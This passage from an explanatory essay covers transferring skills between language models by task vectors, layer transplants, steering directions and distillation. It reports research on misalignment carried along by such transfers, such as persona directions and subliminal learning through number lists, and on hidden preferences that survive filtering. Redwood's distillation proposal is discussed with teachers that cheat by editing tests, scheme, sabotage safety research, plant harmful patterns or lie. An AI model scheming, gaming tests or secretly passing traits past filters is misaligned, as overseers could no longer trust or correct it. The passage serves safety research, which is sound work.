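A task vector lists changes to the weights at particular positions, so it works only if the weights at those positions have the same role in the recipient. In the small network with neurons A and B, the output for the inputs 4 and 1 is 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 13. Suppose fine-tuning raises the output's weight for A from 3 to 4, which raises the output to 14. The task vector adds 1 to the output's first weight. In a recipient with the same two neurons in the opposite order, the first weight belongs to B. Adding the task vector raises B's weight from 2 to 3, and the output rises to 18 instead of 14.

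Averaging these two networks doesn't work either, even though they behave identically. Neuron A has the incoming weights 0.5 and −1, and B has 1 and 1, so both neurons in the averaged network have the weights 0.75 and 0. For the inputs 0 and 1, each original network outputs 2, but the averaged network outputs 0.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning rarely changes the weights enough to move a neuron's function to another position. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) connects task vectors with earlier work on linear mode connectivity. Two networks have this property if performance stays high everywhere on the straight line between their weights. The two reordered networks lack it, since a network with weights halfway between theirs doesn't work. A task vector can be added to any network with the same layout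 as the donor, but the result may not be useful.

If the networks have no shared starting point, an engineer can try to put their neurons in the same order first. One method is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare the neurons' activations. For the input pairs (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 1), neuron A produces 1, 0 and 0, and neuron B produces 5, 5 and 1. If the first neuron in the other network produces 5, 5 and 1, it must be B. Real neurons won't match exactly, so the engineer calculates how strongly each neuron in one layer correlates with each neuron in the other and looks for the pairing P that maximises

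Σᵢ corr(aᵢ, b_P(i))

where aᵢ is neuron i's activations in one network and b_P(i) is those of its partner in the other. Standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly, without trying every possible order. The engineer then reorders the second network's neurons, along with their connections, and repeats the process for the other layers. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa showed in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that matching can make it possible to average independently trained image classifiers, although it worked best with very wide networks.

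Matching neurons one to one assumes that the two networks divide concepts among their neurons in the same way. If one network has a single neuron for cars and the other has ten neurons for different kinds of car, no reordering can pair them up. Some transplants of directions use a more flexible method, which matches a direction in one network with a mixture of neurons in the other.

### Why a transplant carries more than the skill

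Suppose a company fine-tunes a donor to find flaws in software, and the same training also makes it more willing to deceive. A real task vector has billions of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the change that produces the skill is (3, 0) and the change that produces the willingness to deceive is (1, 2). The engineer sees only their sum, (4, 2), which could equally be the sum of (4, 0) and (0, 2), or of countless other pairs. The engineer therefore can't tell from the vector alone which part of it produces the skill. Choosing a smaller λ doesn't help, because it shrinks both changes by the same factor.

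If the engineer finds out the direction of d, perhaps by training another model to be deceptive, they can remove everything in the task vector t that lies along it. This is the same operation as directional ablation, applied to weights:

t' = t − (t·d / d·d) d = (4, 2) − (8/5)(1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2)

The result no longer extends along d at all. Along s it extends 2.4 units, where the pure skill extended 3, so the transplant keeps 80% of the skill. The loss is the squared cosine of the angle between s and d, which is about 63 degrees here:

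cos² = (s·d)² / ((s·s)(d·d)) = 9 / (9 × 5) = 0.2

At 90 degrees the transplant would lose none of the skill, and at 25 degrees it would lose about 82%.

Projection damages the skill because it also removes the part of the skill that points along d. Training added d once, but projection subtracts it 1.6 times. An engineer who knew both the direction of d and how much of it was present could subtract exactly (1, 2) and keep the whole skill. Subtracting a separately trained task vector for deception is an attempt to do this, but the separate training may have produced a different amount of deception.

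A small error in the direction also matters. If the engineer estimates d as (1, 3), which is only 8 degrees off, projecting this out of (4, 2) leaves (3, −1). That vector keeps all of the skill but still extends about 0.45 units along the true d, so the recipient would keep some of the disposition. An engineer who tested only the skill would think the wrong estimate was better than the right one.

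The example depends mainly on the assumption that the effect of s and d together is the sum of their separate effects. This may not hold in real networks. Suppose a neuron computes −1 before the transplant, and s and d each add 0.8 to it. With either one alone, the total is −0.2 and the neuron passes on 0, but with both, the total is 0.6 and the neuron passes on 0.6. A behaviour that depended on this neuron being active would appear only in the combined model, so testing the two changes separately would miss it.

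In practice, the effects of task vectors sometimes add. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, found that task arithmetic works in vision-language models because of weight disentanglement, which roughly means that each task vector affects the model only on its own task. Fine-tuning the model so that its output depends linearly on its weights strengthened this property. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a related pattern inside the network, where the features of a model with two task vectors are close to the sum of the features each vector produces alone.

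However, this evidence comes from tasks with separate inputs, such as photos of cars and photos of road signs. A willingness to deceive can affect answers on any subject, including answers that use the skill, so there is less reason to expect its effects and the skill's to stay separate. The CLIP task vectors were usually nearly perpendicular, but those for similar tasks, such as reading different kinds of digits, overlapped more. A skill and a disposition learned from the same examples may also overlap more.

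The example also assumes that fine-tuning introduced the disposition. If the donor acquired an unwanted goal during pretraining, the goal cancels out when the engineer subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from those after it, so the task vector doesn't contain it. But a recipient with the same pretrained weights already has the goal.

### Copying layers and modules

An engineer can also overwrite part of the recipient with the same part of the donor. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with whole layers. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a pretrained base model, a version trained to reason step by step and a version trained to follow instructions.

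To decide which layers to copy, they measured how similar each layer's activations were to those of the other layers, and looked for the layers where reasoning training had changed these similarities most. In each set, these layers formed one continuous block covering 15–35% of the network. The size of the change in a layer's weights did not indicate whether the layer belonged to this block.

The researchers copied this block from the reasoning model into the instruction-following one, with no further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 maths problems they had used to choose the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Copying equally large blocks from elsewhere in the donor lowered accuracy on average. On 413 further problems, accuracy rose in five of the six recipients, by 0.7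 to 3.6 points.

The chosen blocks also did less damage to the recipients' existing abilities. After the transplant, the recipients still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after transplants from elsewhere.

The recipients could already do a lot of mathematics, so the transplant may have activated an existing skill instead of adding one. Reasoning models write longer solutions, and the transplants generally made the recipients do so too. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the effect of length alone by forcing unmodified recipients to keep writing when they would have stopped. On the 87 problems, this worked better than the transplant in two of the Ministral models, which suggests that those models already had the skill and only needed to use it for longer. On both AIME papers, the transplant worked better in the larger Qwen model and all three Ministral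 models, even in some cases where the forced solutions were longer. The transplant seems to have transferred something beyond a habit of writing at length, but the experiment can't rule out that the recipients already had traces of it.

The transplants did not transfer everything the donors could do. In five of the sets, the donor scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher on trivia questions, but the recipient's score stayed closer to its earlier level than to the donor's. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to transfer a capability without a disposition such as deceptiveness, although recalling facts and deceiving users may depend on different parts of a network.

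Medical knowledge is the strongest candidate for a new skill gained by transfer. Lee and colleagues copied six layers from a medical version of Llama into the general model it came from, and accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. When they replaced the same layers in the medical model with the general model's, accuracy barely changed, going from 73.0% to 73.8%. A developer who tested the medical model by ablation would have concluded that these layers contributed nothing to the medical skill, even though they improved the general model. The same could happen with a disposition, so a developer can't assume that a block is harmless because the original model behaves the same without it.

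Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried smaller transplants in *Beyond Learning*. They copied individual modules, the separate grids of weights inside a layer, choosing those whose average activation differed most between donor and recipient. They report that a transplant between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 doubled the recipient's score on 50 maths problems, from 3 correct answers to 6, with each answer limited to 32 tokens. For each answer length, they tried five numbers of modules and reported the best result, using the same 50 problems to choose the number and measure the gain. They ran each test once and didn't compare the chosen modules with random ones, so the gain could be due to chance.

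The largest relative gain in this experiment came when the base version of Google's Gemma-2-2B received 64 modules from its instruction-tuned version. Its correct answers rose from 3 to 7, compared with 15 for the instruction-tuned version. Because the scoring counted only final answers in a particular format, the modules may have made the base version format its answers as the instruction-tuned version does, without improving its mathematical skill.

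In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) shows how a transplant can fail when the networks have learned from different material. He trained small language models on English children's stories, Python, C and two lower-level forms of code, then measured how well their activations predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences. The model trained on stories scored 0.114. When Parra copied all twelve of its main layers into the four models trained on code, three stayed near 0.07 and the other fell to −0.01.

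The recipients had kept their own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. The copied layers had been trained on the story model's embeddings, so they received inputs in a form they weren't trained to use. When Parra copied the embeddings as well, every recipient reached the donor's level after only four layers. The recipients gained a resemblance to brain activity that training on code hadn't given them, but this resemblance isn't a skill. A recipient with the donor's embeddings and all twelve of its layers is also simply a copy of the donor. Parra points out that a small trained adapter between the embeddings and the copied layers might have made the original transplant work, so its failure doesn't prove that the layers lacked the relevant information.

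### Moving directions between models of different sizes

Layers can't move between models whose layers have different sizes, but a direction can if an engineer translates it first. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this that needs no training:

1. Run two versions of the donor on the same questions, one that shows the skill and one that doesn't, and average the difference in their activations. This gives the skill's direction.
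2. Run the recipient and the donor version without the skill on those questions, with the same prompt for both, and find the main directions along which each model's activations vary.
3. Find the grid of numbers W that best converts the donor's coordinates along its main directions into the recipient's.
4. Use W to convert the skill's direction, and add the result to the recipient's activations at every layer while it runs.

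For example, suppose the donor's directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) correspond to (0, 2) and (1, 0) in the recipient. A skill with the direction (3, 1) in the donor then becomes 3 × (0, 2) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 6). The two models can have different starting points, as long as their representations are similar enough for a linear conversion to work. Models in the same family often learn from much of the same text, which probably helps.

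The researchers first moved the tendency to reason step by step. They found its direction by comparing a donor's activations with and without an instruction to reason that way. Giving the recipient the same instruction shows whether it already had the skill. Gemma-2-9B solved 3.0% of a set of school maths problems when told to give only the answer. With a direction from the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma, it solved 60.1%, but with the plain instruction to reason step by step it solved 66.6%. When the large model was the donor, the small model improved only from 5.8% to 9.5%, and the instruction raised it only to 13.3%. The transplant helped most where an instruction would have helped too, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that it brings out skills the recipient already has but can't add missing ones.

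The researchers then tested mathematical ability that instructions alone had not brought out. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised the 14-billion-weight base model's score on the maths part of the AGIEval benchmark from 61.1% to 71.3%. The fully trained 14-billion-weight model scored lower, at 67.8%, but it was still slightly ahead on a set of olympiad problems, by 37.8% to 36.3%. The base model also began its answers in fewer different ways after the transplant. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction steers the model towards solutions it could already find, much as they think ordinary training after pretraining does.

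The method is of limited use to a developer with a powerful but misaligned donor, who would usually want to move a skill to a weaker model with a better record. Transplants from large models to small ones generally helped less. The method looks more useful when a small donor can activate an ability in a larger model that the developer already trusts. Even then, the direction is the average of everything that differs between the two versions of the donor on those questions. If the training that taught the donor mathematics also made it flatter its users, the direction could contain both the mathematical skill and the flattery.

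### Dispositions that come along

The first clear warnings about inherited dispositions came from merging. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment as well as expertise, so one misaligned model could make the merged model misaligned. They reduced the problem by including examples of safe behaviour in the data used to optimise the merge.

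Merging a bad model with several good ones doesn't necessarily dilute the problem. Merging one bad model with three good ones in equal parts keeps only a quarter of the bad model's task vector, but it shrinks the disposition and the skill in that vector by the same factor. Behaviour also doesn't have to weaken in proportion to the weights, because a neuron can stay above the level at which it fires.

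Later work found a single direction that can transfer misalignment from one model to another. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied Qwen2.5-32B models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They calculated a persona direction from the activations for misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. Another language model judged the recipient's answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

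Across three training runs, 2.83% of the recipient's answers were misaligned (about 23 of 800 per run), compared with about 1.1% (about 9 of 800) when the researchers added random directions of the same size. In a larger test of one direction, 3.55% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.55% without any added direction and 0.38% with a direction for sentiment. The effect is small, but these controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the activations would have produced it.

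Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth training run because only one of its model's 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned, too few to calculate a direction. They disclose this, and the exclusion doesn't undermine the other three transplants. But it makes 2.83% the effect when the donor is noticeably misaligned, not the average risk from fine-tuning a donor on this code. If a transplant from the fourth run had had no more effect than a random direction, the average across all four would have been about 2.4%.

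The persona transplant probably also activated something already present in the recipient, since a simple classifier could detect the persona in the base model's activations before any of this fine-tuning. But the researchers' accounts of which models can express the persona are hard to reconcile. They report that adding the direction mostly makes the base model incoherent, but also that in a later test the base model became misaligned while two instruction-tuned models resisted. A developer couldn't rely on either result to predict how adding the direction would affect a new model.

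The same experiments suggest that the amount of disposition in a task vector depends on how the skill is trained. Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code with LoRA, a method that saves compute by restricting the weight changes to a simple form. The resulting changes pointed along the persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on the same examples. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, since about 22% of answers were misaligned when it was used to train on bad medical advice.

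A developer might therefore do better to keep the disposition out of the donor's task vector than to project it out afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction throughout one LoRA training run, then tested the model without the ablation. It gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction, and it still wrote insecure code nearly as often (8.0% of the time instead of 10.4%). But when they steered a smaller model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They think training compensated for the steering by making the model rely more on the persona.

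Estimating the right direction is also difficult. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code and found cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Projecting out an estimate with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the disposition along the true direction. The persona direction from insecure code had a cosine of only 0.27 with the one from bad medical advice, so removing one would do little to remove the other.

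Drake and Eberstadt tested for an inherited disposition but didn't move a skill with it. Lee, Yoon, Balasubramanian and their colleagues tried to move skills, but their main results don't include tests for deception, refusal or similar dispositions. Hammoud and colleagues measured both expertise and alignment, but in merged models, where whole sets of weights were mixed. A more direct test would repeat the medical transplant with a donor that had also learned to give reckless financial advice, then check the recipient's answers on both subjects. None of the donors in these experiments had a known long-term goal, so it is unclear whether copying a few layers could transfer one.

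## Copying a capability through a model's outputs

A developer can also copy a skill by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of the donor, or teacher, model. This is the main objection to the claim that unreadable weights block extraction, because nobody has to find the skill in the weights. Distillation clearly can copy skills, but it is harder to tell whether it copies other things along with them.

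### How distillation works

To copy a skill at completing medical reports, for example, a developer would:

1. Collect prompts that call for the skill, such as unfinished reports.
2. Run the teacher on the prompts and record its outputs.
3. Give the student the same prompts, and adjust its weights to make the teacher's outputs slightly more likely.
4. Repeat this over many examples, then test the student on new prompts.

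A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p_k is the teacher's probability for token k and q_k is the student's, step 3 usually reduces

L = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a report breaks off after "The X-ray shows a". The teacher gives "fracture" 70%, "shadow" 20% and "lesion" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The student computes a raw score for each word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of L with respect to each score is q_k − p_k, or −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so it raises "fracture" and lowers the other two.

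If the developer can get only text from the teacher, the training target is 100% for the word the teacher wrote and zero for every other word. Over many samples, these targets average out to the teacher's probabilities. Either way, the calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the two networks can have different layouts.

### Distilling a suspect model into a trusted one

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes distillation as a way to keep the skills of a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned. The developers would choose a weaker model that they are confident isn't seriously misaligned, or a network with random weights, and train it on the powerful model's trajectories, which are records of what it did during whole tasks. The student would normally be about as large as the teacher, because the aim is to recover nearly all of the teacher's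 ability.

In the central case, developers would take a skill that the teacher learned through reinforcement learning and distil it into the base model from which that training started. Redwood Research thinks that current base models are probably not coherently misaligned, and that this kind of distillation takes far less computing power than the original reinforcement learning. The student imitates finished solutions that the teacher had to discover by trial and error. Savings on pretraining are less certain. The proposal's author doesn't know whether distillation could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computing power.

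The student might not acquire the teacher's misalignment, because developers can choose the examples it learns from. Suppose they could make the teacher capable only by training it on tasks where it often cheated, for example by editing the tests so that a broken program passed. They worry that the cheating led the teacher to scheme, meaning that it secretly works against them. They might be able to train it to stop cheating on one set of tasks, even if this didn't remove the scheming. They could then collect examples from those tasks, discard any that still contain cheating, and train the student on the rest. If the cheating caused the scheming, a student trained without examples of cheating might not learn to scheme.

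They couldn't simply have filtered the teacher's own training in the same way, because many of its useful attempts also involved some cheating, and discarding them would have left it with much less of the skill. Reinforcement learning would also have rewarded any cheating that got past the filter. During distillation, the teacher gains nothing by finding gaps in the filter, unless it is already scheming.

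The author lists several ways the plan could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to catch. If the student has to learn safety research, its examples will include the teacher's safety research, which the teacher could have sabotaged in ways that reviewers miss. A scheming teacher could also plant harmful patterns in the examples.

Even a perfect filter might not prevent the student from becoming misaligned. Harmless examples could still reveal so much about the teacher that training on them rebuilds a similar structure inside the student. Or the cause of the teacher's misalignment could affect the student too. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, distillation will produce another one, and the author thinks this case might be "basically hopeless". Overall, the author considers such techniques mildly to moderately promising, partly because distillation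 takes little enough compute to repeat with different examples.

### Traits in lists of numbers

Experimental evidence suggests that training on harmless examples can pass a disposition from one model to another. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

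Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) repeated the number experiment with open models. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it was obsessed with an animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on them without the instruction about animals. They asked this copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. The share of answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9% before fine-tuning and rose to as much as 50.4% after fine-tuning on numbers from a model told it was obsessed with wolves.

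Other traits didn't transfer. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins, and none at all in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found strong, consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, but in Qwen they found such effects for only four animals.

Controls make it unlikely that the numbers contained a code for the animal. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Blank and colleagues also trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. The student's activations barely moved in the direction associated with each trait, while those of students with biased teachers moved steadily in that direction. A filter for bad content can't remove this signal, because no single example contains any.

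### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. Let the teacher and student begin with the same weights θ, and let the teacher's training change its weights to θ + Δ. The shift Δ is the teacher's task vector. For an input x, let J(x) be the grid of derivatives that gives the change in each output per unit of change in each weight. If the shift is small,

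teacher's output − student's output ≈ J(x)Δ

The student now takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs, summed over the training inputs. With step size η, its weights change by

δ = η Σ J(x)ᵀ (teacher's output − student's output) ≈ η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x) Δ

This is the linear form that Madl (2026) uses in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, apart from an average in place of the sum. To find out whether the student moved the way the teacher did, take the dot product of the two changes:

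Δ · δ ≈ η Σ Δᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) Δ = η Σ |J(x)Δ|²

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to the trait.

A network with two weights shows how a trait can move this way. Let its number score be w₁ + w₂ and its owl score be w₁. Teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training the teacher to like owls shifts its weights by (2, 0) to (3, 1). This raises its owl score from 1 to 3 and, as a side effect, its number score from 2 to 4. The student trains only on the teacher's number score. Its error is 2 and the derivatives of the number score are (1, 1), so with a step size of 0.1 its weights change by (0.2, 0.2), and its owl score rises from 1 to 1.2. If training continues until the number scores match, the student's weights reach (2, 2) and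 its owl score reaches 2, a rise half as large as the teacher's.

The proof uses the shared starting point twice. First, sharing a starting point ensures that the outputs differ only because of Δ, whereas two networks with different starting weights would also disagree for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training. Second, it ensures that the same J appears on both sides of the product, which makes the result a square. If the student starts elsewhere and has derivatives K(x), the corresponding term is K(x)Δ · J(x)Δ, which can be negative. For example, suppose another student has weights (1, 3), the same rule for its owl score, and a number score of w₂ − w₁. Its number score also starts at 2, but raising it changes the weights by (−0.2, 0.2), so its owl score falls from 1 to 0.8.

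The theorem covers only one small step, and the dot product can be zero if the shift doesn't change the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. It applies to both traits and skills, since Δ contains everything the teacher learned after the two models separated.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect continues beyond one training step. They used a small image network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student had never trained on images of digits, but it recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

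The student's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive on 78% of the steps, and these small contributions added up. When the researchers subtracted the part of each update along this direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. A developer could use the same subtraction to block an unwanted trait, but only with examples that measure the trait.

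In a similar network, Madl used the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's shift to predict, before training the student, how much would transfer. Across 54 kinds of random noise, this cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy the student later reached. When the teacher and student had different starting weights, the student did no better than guessing.

### How fragile the effect is in language models

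The effect is less predictable in language models. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts weight changes to a simple form. A lower LoRA rank restricts them more. For wolves, the effect was strongest at rank 32 and had vanished by rank 512. Fine-tuning all the weights produced no effect for any animal.

The effect also depended on the wording around the questions. The 50.4% figure comes from tests with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which had also preceded the numbers during training. The figure fell to 19.9% when the opening instruction named ChatGPT instead, and to 12.9% with no instruction. Switching off the fine-tuning only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, which suggests that the student had tied the preference to words that appeared in every training example.

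Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations by roughly one such vector. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student built on the same model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats too. In their tests, removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction was enough to cause the transfer.

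This account also explains why preferences for some animals didn't transfer. The researchers tried 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them, adding the vector directly to the model produced no preference, and none of those four transferred through numbers. Different models represent cats with different vectors, which have different side effects on numbers. Vectors from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

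Like Nief and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights. They also found none when they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual algorithms, which scale the update for each weight separately. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes both limits. Its experiments strengthened the effect by replacing the teacher's instruction with a trained vector. The trait then transferred under full fine-tuning and, after a long search for suitable settings, under plain gradient descent. Transfer under these conditions therefore seems possible but dependent on a stronger signal. Fine-tuning all of a student's weights probably reduces the risk of transferring a weak preference, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong one won't transfer.

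A student that doesn't show its teacher's trait after distillation may still show it later. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps a running average of recent gradients and uses it in each update. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) copied only this average from a student of an owl-loving teacher into a student of a neutral one. The copy didn't immediately affect the recipient's outputs, but as training continued on unrelated data, the recipient's weights changed differently than they would have without it.

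Xu then put pairs of students, one from each teacher, through three kinds of further training, each designed to draw out the stored difference in its own way. Depending on the training, the biased teacher's effect on the student's preference for owls was −0.658, 0.008 or 0.658, in units of log-likelihood. The same stored signal could therefore lower that preference, leave it almost unchanged or raise it. With ordinary training data in random order, 29 of 42 continuations gave a positive effect and 13 a negative one. These models had only about a billion weights or fewer. A developer could delete the running average after distillation, but the student's weights would keep whatever had already reached them.

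### Transfer between unrelated models

Choosing a student from a different model family may not prevent traits from transferring. The effect fell to nearly zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, but the theorem does not show that a shared starting point is necessary. It gives one sufficient condition for transfer, and traits can also transfer in other ways.

One route from teacher to student is the relation between words, which different models learn in similar ways. Madl gave a teacher a strong preference for one word, such as "seven", and excluded that word from the student's training. The probability that the student wrote the word on neutral prompts still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The teacher's preference had also made "eight" and "nine" more likely, and a language model's output weights for these words overlap with those for "seven". When Madl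 edited the student's output weights to remove the overlap, the probability fell below 0.1%. Madl reports that this route doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point.

Flattery was harder to remove. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false statements, and excluded words that mark agreement or correction from the student's training. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it. This result is less surprising than learning from lists of numbers, because the training prompts contained situations that call for agreement or correction. The setup is also closer to what developers would do, since a student can hardly learn to advise users without examples of advice.

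*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden preferences can pass between model families through ordinary-looking text, even after the text is filtered. Student models trained on clean data almost never had these preferences.

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) found a way to detect some of these preferences. They used a standard program to turn each answer in a dataset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt. Then they averaged the differences over the dataset and looked for the words whose meanings were closest to that average. When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the teacher, the 20 closest words included one related to the hidden preference 97% of the time, with a false positive rate of 7%. When the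 clean answers came from other models, the rates were 57% and 11%.

The method works because the signal is in the dataset as a whole, whereas the filter in Redwood Research's proposal would inspect trajectories one at a time. The method often identifies only a general subject, such as religion for a dataset that favours Catholicism, and it can't tell approval from disapproval. Each dataset also had a single preference throughout. A developer with a misaligned teacher may not have an unbiased version of it for comparison. The version from before reinforcement learning could be used instead, but it would also lack the skill, so the differences would reflect both the bias and the skill.

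### Leaving a skill behind

Distillation can also copy a model incompletely. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one picked it up much faster, because the imitation had suppressed its Korean without removing it.

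A network with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never encountered the language. The researchers got similar results with arithmetic, where they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Both students imitated the same outputs, so what remained hidden in each student depended on its starting weights.

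In practice, nobody has a perfect English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used standard unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted skill in the original model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Results were worse when unlearning had worked poorly on the teacher. One method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was meant to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

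Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student is a fresh random network. With α = 0.6 and the researchers' β of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5 would give 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.29. Larger values of α cost more computing power to repair and make the unwanted skill harder to recover. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

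These results matter for the choice of student in Redwood Research's proposal. Distilling into the teacher's own base model takes relatively little compute, but that model shares the teacher's starting weights, which is the condition for the theorem to apply. The student would also keep anything unwanted already in the base model. A random network avoids both problems but takes far more compute to train. A trusted model from another family is a compromise, because it already has general knowledge and doesn't share the teacher's starting weights, though it can still pick up preferences from the text.

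As with gradient routing, developers have to know what they want to remove. If they had a method that worked across all the examples, they could suppress a known disposition in the teacher, such as flattery, but not a goal that nobody has noticed.

### Imitating a goal without having one

A student can acquire a disposition, such as a preference for owls, in full from a small change in its activations. A goal is harder to infer from examples, because the trajectories show only what the teacher did in situations the developers chose, and many different goals could have led to the same actions there. The student's behavior in other situations depends on how it generalizes from those examples.

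Redwood Research speculates that the student might behave like a prediction of the various agents that could have produced the examples, rather than settle on one goal. If the teacher was a schemer, these agents might scheme too, but with different strategies, some bad enough for developers to notice. They also couldn't control how the student responds to further training, which a coherent schemer might be able to do. Developers could then train the student to imitate people or a weaker trusted model, and use a little reinforcement learning to bring back the skill, though this last step might also bring back the scheming. The student might also copy the teacher so exactly that it predicts even the teacher's rare betrayals.

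The proposal also suggests using the student to find bad examples that people have missed. At first, a trusted student is too weak to recognise subtle sabotage in the teacher's research. By the end of training it can produce similar sabotage, so it must have learned to recognise it along the way. If the student isn't yet misaligned at that point, developers could ask it which examples look wrong and get an honest answer. They could make this more likely by leaving the most suspicious examples until last. The idea relies on the bad examples being the only source of the misalignment. If the student had already absorbed the teacher's goal from harmless examples, it could lie when asked.

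## What interpretability methods can locate, remove and reuse

Instead of relying on a student model to point out bad examples, developers could look inside the donor. To take out a skill and leave a goal behind, a method for looking inside would have to do four things:

1. Find the parts of the network that serve the skill.
2. Show that none of these parts are missing.
3. Show that the parts serve nothing else.
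4. Express them in a form that another system can use.

An interpretability method can succeed at locating, removing or reusing a skill and fail at the other two. Suppose parts P and Q of a donor model can each close brackets without the other's help, and P also helps the model pursue a hidden goal. If an experimenter switches off everything except P, the model still closes brackets, so P is enough for the skill. But deleting P wouldn't remove the skill, because Q would still be there, and copying P into another model would also copy something that served the hidden goal. The experimenter could discover Q by deleting P and testing the skill again. To discover P's other use, they would have to search through everything else the model does, including its rare behaviors.

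### Sparse autoencoders

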